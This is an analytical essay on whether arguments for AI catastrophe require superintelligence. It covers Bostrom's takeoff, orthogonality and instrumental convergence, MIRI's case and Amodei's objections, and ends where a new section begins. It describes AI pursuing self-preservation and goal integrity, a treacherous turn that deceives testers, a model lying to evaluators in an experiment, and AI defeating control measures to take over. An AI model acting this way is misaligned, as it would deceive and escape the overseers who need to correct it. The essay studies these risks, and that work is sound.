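# Does the Case for AI Catastrophe Need the Concept of Superintelligence?

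## What superintelligence means and the argument built on it

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence, usually artificial, that greatly exceeds human intelligence. It is the central concept in the best-known argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. In that argument, people build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, its goals conflict with human interests, and nobody can stop it. As early as 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Since then, the argument has become a main reason for the field of AI alignment, whose researchers try to give advanced AI the goals that people want it to have.

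Critics object that the concept of superintelligence is too vague to support such a conclusion. Many people who worry about AI reply that their case doesn't need the concept, because less exotic systems would be dangerous enough. Whether they are right depends on what the concept contributes to the argument.

### Definitions

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave an early and influential statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that later authors usually date to 1965. He began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In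 his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) opens with this passage as a summary of the whole later argument, including the danger.

The standard definition today comes from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He tentatively defined a superintelligence as any intellect that is far better than humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". He left open how it would be built and whether it would be conscious.

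Writers differ on whom a superintelligent machine must surpass. Good compared his machine with any one person. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), used the best human brains as the standard. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. A machine could meet the first two standards but not the third, since billions of people with laboratories, factories and armies can do a great deal that no individual can. Bostrom's 2014 wording refers only to "humans", so it does not settle which standard applies.

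Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, it is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

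Under the collective form, a million well-organised human-level programs might count as a superintelligence, although none of them is smarter than a competent person. So someone who argues from a crowd of ordinary machines instead of one brilliant one may still be using Bostrom's concept.

Human-level AI can do roughly any intellectual task a person could do from a computer, about as well as a skilled person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term with a less settled meaning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use it for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, a higher standard than human-level AI. They reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Superhuman skill at one task is not enough for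 any of these terms. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any person, but it is neither human-level AI nor AGI because it can do nothing else.

### The argument, step by step

Bostrom's argument starts with takeoff, the passage from moderately capable AI to far more capable AI. He framed the speed of takeoff as a contest between two quantities. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Writing I for the system's intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, the heuristic is

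dI/dt = O / R

At first people supply nearly all of O. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself, so O grows in proportion to I, or O = aI for some constant a. If R stays constant, then dI/dt = (a/R)I, which is exponential growth. If each improvement makes the next one harder, so that R also rises in proportion to I, growth is only linear. Even exponential growth can be slow, since a/R determines the doubling time, which could be days or decades.

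In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini find neither the defenders of this step nor its critics fully convincing. One basic doubt is that perhaps we can say only that one system is more intelligent than another, never that it is 1.4 times as intelligent, in which case "in proportion to I" has no meaning. In the step's defence, they note that the proportionality need only hold for enough rounds of improvement to reach superintelligence.

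This step needs only AI that is good enough at AI research to speed it up, and superintelligence is the result. Bales and colleagues point out that even the word "intelligence" isn't needed, because the same reasoning works for any capability that contributes to its own growth, such as skill at designing and training neural networks.

The next step in the argument is Bostrom's claim that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by being first. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. If takeoff lasts weeks and the nearest rival project is a year behind, the leading system will for a while have no opponent of its own kind. It could then become what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent that faces no significant opposition and can determine global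 policy alone. He thought intelligence could bring this much power partly because humanity owes its dominant position to its brains and not to its muscles or teeth, as he observed in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book.

The argument relies most on the concept of superintelligence when it claims that an AI could take over the world. A machine about as able as a clever person has no obvious way to do this, whereas one that far exceeds everybody at science, strategy and persuasion might find several. But the advantage depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, including other AIs, so a superintelligence among a hundred equals has no decisive advantage. A weaker system might have one if the world's defences were poor, just as a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might be of little use for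 that now.

Power in the hands of a benevolent machine need not be a disaster, so Bostrom needs a claim about goals as well. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine could have that skill to a superb degree and care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a beach. (Müller and Cannon object that the argument needs general intelligence for its claim about losing control and only this instrumental kind for its claim about goals, to which Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the instrumental kind suffices for both.)

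Superintelligence is the hard case for the orthogonality thesis. Few people would expect a chess program to be kind, but many would expect a mind far more intelligent than ours to be wise, and the thesis is meant to counter that expectation. It concerns which goals such a mind could have, and Bostrom did not claim that it predicts which goals developers will produce, though he thought a simple goal would probably be easier to build in than a humane one.

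An odd goal is not necessarily dangerous. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might do so without harming anyone. Bostrom's answer is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims (he listed five) are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can still work towards its goal.
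- Goal-content integrity, because an agent whose goal someone has changed will no longer pursue the old one.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection, because better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- Resource acquisition, because matter and energy can serve almost any end.

Modest goals offer only limited protection. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it has a reason to keep checking.

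Intelligence matters to this step in two ways that are easily confused. First, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the instrumental reasons that apply to it. This is a matter of degree and presumably begins well below superintelligence. Second, intelligence bears on whether an agent will seek *unlimited* resources. Bostrom derived that drive mainly for a singleton with cheap and powerful technology, and he conceded that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. Critics have raised other objections. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Bales and colleagues remark that usefulness for a wide range of possible goals is irrelevant if real systems will have goals from a narrow part of that range.

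If all of this holds, catastrophe follows, because people are a possible threat to such an agent, are made of usable matter, and depend on land, energy and food that the agent could put to other uses. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to answer the objection that developers would test the machine first. An AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. This passage of the 2014 book also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. The AI need not have planned the change long in advance. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy may give helpful answers for years, until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal better.

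A drawback of this reply is that if safe and unsafe machines would both behave well in the laboratory, good test results are weak evidence of safety, and it is hard to see what observation could reassure anyone. The deceptive version of the turn requires an AI that understands its situation and a moment when resistance to it would fail. Superintelligence would make such a moment more likely, but the balance of power at that moment decides whether the turn succeeds.

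### Four assumptions in one word

The word "superintelligence" often carries four assumptions. These are a level of ability far above the human, generality across domains, a single unified agent, and a sudden arrival. Only the first two are part of Bostrom's definition. His phrase "an intellect" suggests the third, but his collective form of superintelligence has many members, and in the 2012 paper he allowed that a population of advanced software agents might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of distinct persons. The fourth comes from the takeoff step of the argument. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for societies to adapt, and *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014) treats a rapid transition as increasing a risk that exists anyway.

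A system can have some of these four properties without the others. AlphaGo has the level but not the generality. An economy full of human-level programs that improve over thirty years would have the generality but, at least at the start, none of the other three.

The steps in Bostrom's argument also depend on these four features to different degrees. His version of decisive strategic advantage requires level, unity and suddenness together, since rival superintelligences that arrived at the same time could check one another. Orthogonality requires none of the four. Generality looks like the easiest requirement to weaken. Bales and colleagues hold that an AI need only be very capable at tasks useful for gaining power, and they suggest "supercapability" as a better name for what matters. The required level may be lower too. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets it at advanced capability combined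 with planning and strategic awareness.

### Three meanings of "require"

Saying that the argument requires superintelligence could mean that its conclusion does not follow without it. By this strict test, the argument does not need the concept if its conclusion is weak. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes several arguments that involve no superintelligent agent. In one, AI lets a handful of people complete destructive projects that used to need many willing people. An argument of this kind may be enough to show that there is some chance of disaster, although AI Impacts concedes that the size of the effect is an open question.

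A more interesting claim is that the conclusion survives but becomes much less probable. Let C be a catastrophe of the relevant kind and S the arrival of superintelligence. Then

P(C) = P(C|S) × P(S) + P(C|not S) × P(not S)

Suppose, for illustration, that S has a probability of 50%, and that catastrophe has a probability of 20% with superintelligence and 1% without it. The total probability of catastrophe is then 10.5%, 10 points of which come from cases with superintelligence. Someone with these estimates needs the concept, even if a valid argument exists without it. If the 1% were 15%, the total would be 17.5%, 7.5 points of which would come from cases without superintelligence. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophic risk as meant to show that the risk is plausible, not to prove it, so this probabilistic sense of "need" is the natural one for most of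 the debate.

Or the concept might be just the usual way of presenting the argument. One can test this by replacing the word "superintelligence" with a list of the abilities the argument uses and checking whether any step fails. If no step fails, showing that the word is hopelessly vague would undermine the usual presentation but do little damage to the argument itself.

### Kinds of catastrophe

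The answer also depends on how bad an outcome C is. Usage varies, but a catastrophe in the broad sense is any event that does very large and lasting damage worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by permanent loss of control over the future. Disempowerment means that nearly all humans have lost the ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not they survive. Permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, but if people regained control after fifty years, it would have been a catastrophe only in the broad sense.

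An AI would need different abilities to cause mass death, extinction or permanent disempowerment. It could release a pathogen that kills millions without having lasting control over the world. To cause extinction, it would have to kill people everywhere, even on remote islands, but it still wouldn't need lasting control, because it could destroy itself in the same attack. To disempower people permanently, one or more AIs would have to keep control against every later attempt to take it back, and this outcome comes closest to Bostrom's singleton. Müller and Cannon, who reject the argument for existential risk, still accept that AI without superintelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

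## The view that superintelligence is what makes AI catastrophic

Some of the people most worried about AI build their case on the concept of superintelligence. In their view, people can notice, contain and correct a dangerous AI while it is weaker than they are, but not once it is much stronger. The best-known defence of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay mainly by Rob Bensinger and written independently of the book, makes much the same case more briefly. It reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%"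 unless governments act aggressively and soon.

### A definition that includes winning

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish superhuman AI from superintelligence in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page of the book's online supplement. Superhuman AI has whatever general ability separates humans from chimpanzees, and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. It might be only slightly better, and the best humans might still beat it at a few tasks. A superintelligence outstrips human intelligence so far that no individual or real group of people can compete with it in any practically important domain.

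This definition is stricter than Bostrom's, which did not settle whether the machine must outdo one person or all of them together. War, persuasion and technology are all practically important, so a machine that no group of people can compete with in any of them would, almost by definition, win a fight with humanity. The definition leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine, how soon, and what goals it would have. Someone who doubts that intelligence brings so much power can accept the definition and still say that nothing will ever meet it.

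Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that extinction strictly requires superintelligence, which they call "plausibly overkill". They use "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably for most of their book, and the AIs in its extinction scenario start out only slightly smarter than people. So the claim that the danger depends on superintelligence is best read as meaning that a moderately superhuman AI might kill everyone, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals almost certainly would.

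*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* (2025) also answers critics who demand a precise definition of intelligence, pointing out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. In the paper, "intelligence" is a label for an observed capability, roughly skill at predicting and steering the world, which explains why humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees none. The fire analogy works better for intelligence than for superintelligence, because people had seen forest fires long before they had a theory of combustion, but nobody has yet seen a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

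### Why people could stop a weaker system

MIRI's case that an AI's level of capability matters starts with what useful work requires. Stockfish, the leading chess program, always plays to win and changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks it. MIRI holds that long and difficult tasks in the real world require the same persistence and skill at getting around obstacles. Companies want AI with these qualities, but MIRI argues that such an AI would also treat a person who tries to shut it down or change its goals as an obstacle.

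MIRI thinks an AI that tries to evade its operators may be only a nuisance while it is less intelligent than people. Its attempts will usually be clumsy, and the operators can then retrain it and learn from what happened. MIRI cites an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model reasoned strategically but incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI thinks such early failures mislead observers, who see the clumsiness and conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

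A much stronger system could carry out Bostrom's treacherous turn competently. It could prepare several routes to a takeover at once, and only one would have to work. MIRI suggests picturing such a system as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which gives them about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. But it argues that such minds would need fewer experiments, because they would plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe.

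### From danger to near-certainty

A simple model shows what the large gap in ability adds. Let m be the probability that an AI has goals that would lead it to disempower people, and f the probability that people fail to stop it when it tries. The probability of disaster from that system is then

P = m × f

Suppose m is 0.9. If people would stop nine attempts out of ten, f is 0.1 and P is 9%, and people learn something from each attempt they stop. If the AI is a superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, f is close to 1 and P is about 90%. Weaker premises leave people a reasonable chance of defending themselves, so they don't support near-certainty. But the high figure also depends on m. Someone who puts m at 0.2 gets a P of 20% even if they agree that a superintelligence would always win.

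So the book also has to argue that m is high, which it does by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people ended up with drives that only roughly tracked it, such as a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to junk food. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, retells the book's parable of Mink, a chatbot trained to maximise user engagement. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with it all day. In a version with one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone. The parable is meant to show that developers cannot predict which goal training will produce, and MIRI adds that most possible goals leave no room for people.

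Superintelligence matters to m as well as to f, because of what MIRI calls the "first critical try". Developers can experiment safely only on systems that are too weak to take over, but their methods then have to work on a system that is strong enough to do so. In the forum discussion of *The Problem*, a defender of MIRI's position compared this to raising a dragon in a city. However much experience the owners have with the baby dragon, they must get the adult right the first time, even if it takes ten years to grow. Suppose two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. If half of them show up early and the owners foresee half of the rest, they are still unprepared for six.

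One critic in that discussion replied that a change of conditions does not by itself show that a method will fail. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. To show that failure is likely, one must say which differences matter and why. The critic agreed that the most worrying case is an AI that deliberately hides its intentions. But the ability to scheme might appear well before the ability to take over the world. If developers have a method that prevents scheming when AI first becomes capable of it, there is no obvious reason for that method to fail exactly when takeover becomes possible.

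This seems a good reply to the claim of near-certainty, but not to the claim of serious risk. The dragon comparison gives a reason to expect surprises, but to reach a probability above 90% one must also think that at least one of them would be fatal and that nobody would correct it in time.

Several reviewers ended up in roughly this position. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) holds that the only question that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the case for putting it above 98%. Alexander guesses that MIRI's own figure is between 95% and 99%, and puts his below 25%. But he thinks it is hard to get the chance of the worst outcome within a decade below 5–10%, even by multiplying together doubts about how soon smarter-than-human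 AI will arrive, how fast it will spread and how long it will need to overcome people. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are more hostile. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to respond to, which is why they chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Human-level AI as a brief stage

Many people prefer to argue from weaker premises, such as the danger of AI at roughly human level. Those who hold the superintelligence view can reply that AI would not stay at that level for long, and their argument does not depend on any particular forecast. Thousands of people can do AI research, but no person or group has ever been able to overpower the rest of humanity, so that is presumably much harder. An AI that could overpower humanity could therefore probably also do AI research, and so improve AI. If so, any system strong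 enough to defeat humanity is already close to producing something stronger. The modest versions of the argument would then accurately describe a short stage on the way to superintelligence.

The comparison concerns what an AI could do. What it would do also depends on whether it wants a more capable successor and on how quickly AI can be improved. By MIRI's own reasoning, a misaligned AI would resist any change to its goals, and nobody yet knows how to give a new system the goals one intends, so the AI would have the same reason as people to be wary of building a superintelligence. People might still build one with its help. If improving AI takes years and a takeover takes weeks, an AI that had only just become strong enough might act at once. If improvement takes days, it would do better to wait, since a short delay could turn a risky attempt into a safe one.

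MIRI also has direct reasons to expect a short stage. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. In Go, according to MIRI, AI went in one year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one to the best.

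Go may be an unusual case. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outperforms every human at it. A commenter objected that this is false of chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and even buying things online. Computers played passable amateur chess in the 1960s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. One defender of the essay conceded that MIRI's claim was hyperbole, but maintained that skilled humans are far below the best possible performance. That is probably right, and it implies that AI can far surpass us, but not that it will do so quickly.

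The conclusion depends heavily on speed. One critic in the discussion thought a takeover would look about three times less likely if people had three years to study near-human AIs and put them to work on safety before superintelligence arrived. The defender who had raised the dragon comparison doubted that the extra years would save anyone. He expected fewer than two-thirds of the solutions companies found in safe conditions to work in dangerous ones, and thought even two-thirds would not be enough.

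The claim that human-level AI is a brief stage supports two conclusions. The first is that the modest arguments eventually lead to superintelligence, which could be true even if the stage lasted ten years. The second is that people will have almost no time to learn from human-level systems, which would be false if the stage lasted even a few years. The claim that disaster is nearly certain depends much more on the second conclusion.

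### What AI research shows so far

Human-level AI will be a brief stage only if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, to include processes that explode, those that only multiply the speed of progress, and those whose gains soon fizzle out. Evidence that AI contributes to AI research shows that the process has begun, but not which of these forms it will take.

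AI appears to have begun speeding up AI development. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), reported that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, where he is chief executive, and was already "substantially accelerating" the company's work on its next models. He thought that one generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next by itself. Amodei can see this work from the inside, but he gives no measurement of the acceleration, and his company sells the models.

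Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings. The company has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues, also in September 2026, described the feedback loops as "not currently strong enough". Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

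A rapid rise in the share of work that AI leads is compatible with a modest effect on the speed of progress. Suppose that AI does a fraction s of the work in no time at all, while the rest takes as long as before and cannot run in parallel. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

With s at 26%, progress is about 1.35 times as fast. To double it, s would have to reach 50%. (Anthropic's index is not a measure of time saved, so this is only an illustration.)

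The same formula explains why slow acceleration today is weak evidence against a sharp one later. At 90% automation the speed-up is 10-fold, and at 99% it is 100-fold. On this model, most of the gain comes at the end, when people stop being the bottleneck. That gain may not come if the last few per cent prove very hard to automate, or if research has to wait for computing power and experiments. The evidence to autumn 2026 is therefore consistent with AI passing through the human level either quickly or slowly, but it counts against the claim that the explosion is already under way.

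### Amodei's objection to inevitability

Amodei does not object to the claim about power. He expects AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields, perhaps soon, and thinks that a large population of such systems would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. In the model above, he accepts that f could be high, but he disagrees with those who think they can show that m is high too.

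As Amodei describes it, their argument applies instrumental convergence to training. A model trained on many different goals develops either a tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads it to do so, and it carries this over to the real world. Amodei objects that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a neat theory about training turns out to be wrong.

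He thinks the most important hidden assumption is that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow, coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that a model instead picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters, or "personas", from the human writing it is first trained on. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model a wholly new goal.

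Amodei offers a more moderate argument instead. He argues that AI models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all other players. He therefore considers misalignment a real risk, but does not think first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable.

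In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), Shapira and Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, discuss this part of the essay under the heading "The 'Inevitability' Strawman". The complaint that Amodei wrongly attributes a claim of inevitability to MIRI has some basis. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and argues at length that governments can prevent it by halting development. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "If" for the same reason. But this does not fully answer Amodei's objection, because he also denies that the argument shows misalignment to be probable, and MIRI's case requires it to be very probable.

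The criticism about a single narrow goal is also partly mistaken. MIRI draws a comparison with evolution, in which people ended up with goals far more complex than the one natural selection shaped them for, and it expects something similar of AI. Its argument requires an AI that persistently pursues some set of objectives that does not include human survival.

Amodei's point about personas is harder for MIRI to answer. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be fatal for people, which treats a future AI's goal as something like a draw from an enormous range. If training on human writing makes humanlike motives much more likely than others, the proportion of fatal goals in that range is a poor guide to the risk. MIRI could reply that a humanlike persona may be only surface behaviour, as when a tiger learns not to bite its trainer, and might not survive a large increase in capability. Experiments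 on current models can't fully settle this, and Amodei grants that a model may behave differently in testing and in use.

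## The view that the concept fails and takes the argument with it

MIRI and Amodei disagree about how likely AI is to turn against people, but both think a sufficiently intelligent machine could overpower humanity. Some critics reject that premise. They think "superintelligence" does not refer to anything coherent, and that the case for catastrophe is much weaker without it. A leading version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

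Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over several decades. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they deny that it resembles a separate species. They offer this as a worldview, not a proof, and describe what they take to be the median outcome without giving probabilities.

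### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a familiar chart that ranks species along one line of intelligence and puts a future AI far beyond humans. They argue that intelligence has no clear definition, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and co-authors, replies that one thing can clearly exceed another in a quality that has several dimensions. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence. The 2025 paper cites a half-serious paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a person, because size, like intelligence, has many dimensions. It is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet certainly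 is. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay by the newsletter writer oliviahelens, makes the same point about mice and people.

A little algebra makes the reply more exact. Suppose an AI scores aᵢ and a person scores hᵢ in each domain i, and wᵢ is the weight that someone gives to that domain. If aᵢ is greater than hᵢ in every domain, then

Σ wᵢaᵢ > Σ wᵢhᵢ

for any weights, provided that none is negative and at least one is positive. People can then agree that the AI is ahead without agreeing on what intelligence is. Bostrom's definition, which asks for superiority in virtually all domains, comes close to this condition, so it doesn't need a single scale.

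The objection is stronger against uneven systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which is far above humans in some areas and far below them in others. Whether a savant is more intelligent than a person depends entirely on how much weight each area gets. Bales and colleagues raised a similar doubt about Bostrom's equation for takeoff, so the objection is a bigger problem for claims about how fast intelligence will grow than for the definition of superintelligence.

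Narayanan and Kapoor think the more important mistake is to focus on intelligence instead of power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Power differs from capability, which is roughly what a system can do when it has the chance. An AI that could find a flaw in any bank's software has little power if it runs on a computer with no network connection. A crude trading program may have a lot of power if its owner lets it spend a billion dollars.

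Narayanan and Kapoor support the distinction with human history. Modern people differ little biologically from their remote ancestors, but better knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. By that standard, Narayanan and Kapoor remark, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with pre-technological ones.

This shows that intelligence is not enough for great power, but it doesn't show that intelligence is unnecessary. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks how people developed technology, if not through intelligence. It concedes that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but notes that they hire physicists. It argues that power also takes courage and goals, but that a computer doesn't need courage and will get goals from its users.

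Narayanan and Kapoor count the use of tools as part of human ability, so they compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent. They make an exception for chess, where speed of calculation decides the game and a human partner can do little better than defer to the program. In slides for a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts the computational limits on people in chess with intrinsic limits in writing and limits of knowledge in medical research. He and Kapoor hold that most tasks aren't like chess, and predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

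The 2026 essay objects that the comparison is true "by construction", since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but the person had become useless by about 2013. The author adds that slowness was not what held people back in predicting protein structures, where accuracy stayed at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

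The comparison also can't by itself show that people would stay in control, because it assumes they already control the AI. People with AI are at least as capable as AI alone only if that AI works for them. If the most capable system acts against them, they have to rely on other systems they can trust, which may be weaker.

### Keeping power away from capable machines

Having replaced intelligence with capability and power, Narayanan and Kapoor restate the worry as a chain with two links. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably increase indefinitely, and they call it "irrelevant" whether it is humanlike or superhuman. As they see it, people who fear superintelligence have given up on the first link. Those people expect very capable systems to become powerful whatever anyone does, and so they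 work on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would break the chain at the first link, mostly by methods that engineers already use:

- Auditing checks, before deployment and periodically afterwards, how well a system does what its developers say it does.
- Monitoring looks for unexpected behaviour while the system runs, so that people can step in when they need to.
- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold.
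- Under the rule of least privilege, each program gets access only to what its task requires.
- Reversible design lets people undo what a system has done.

They also mention using simpler, more reliable AIs to oversee more capable ones. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without really checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

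Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to control their AI mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They expect regulation to reinforce this pressure. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has done well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

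Cars are a favourable example because crashes are visible and everyone knows which company made the car. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets and regulators did not do enough about social media, whose harms are hard to trace to a product. An AI that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do otherwise would be more like social media, because there would be no series of small accidents beforehand to drive customers away.

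The AI Futures Project accepts control for the early stages, when AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. Alexander and his co-authors even allow that control might work indefinitely if AI remained unimpressive and had little agency, but they don't expect AI to stay that way. They explain why this matters with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens: a good password will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Organisations that face such enemies need to know whether their own agents are loyal, which is a question of alignment.

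This reply depends on how capable the AI is. Passwords fail against Mossad because of its resources and skill, and a disloyal but incompetent agent might never get past an audit. So the reply brings a very high level of capability back into the argument, though that capability need not be called superintelligence.

Another reply is that people will hand over power voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions are too cautious for that. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Alexander and his co-authors answer that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their guide, cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot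 for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year before. They consider this a sensible use, since even an unreliable AI can help catch errors. Neither figure measures how often doctors let an AI overrule them, which is what would matter for whether they are handing over power.

Hospitals may be the wrong example, because the AI Futures Project's scenario depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that the American military already uses AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes". Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That limit is reasonable for an essay, but it excludes the organisations that could hand AI the most destructive power.

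People could also keep formal control while handing most decisions to AI. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect AI to make most of the decisions that Tim Cook now makes at Apple. Its author asks what human brains would then be for, but worries about having misunderstood Narayanan's view. Least privilege gives little protection here, because an AI that runs a company needs access to nearly everything in it.

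### Misalignment as a speculative risk

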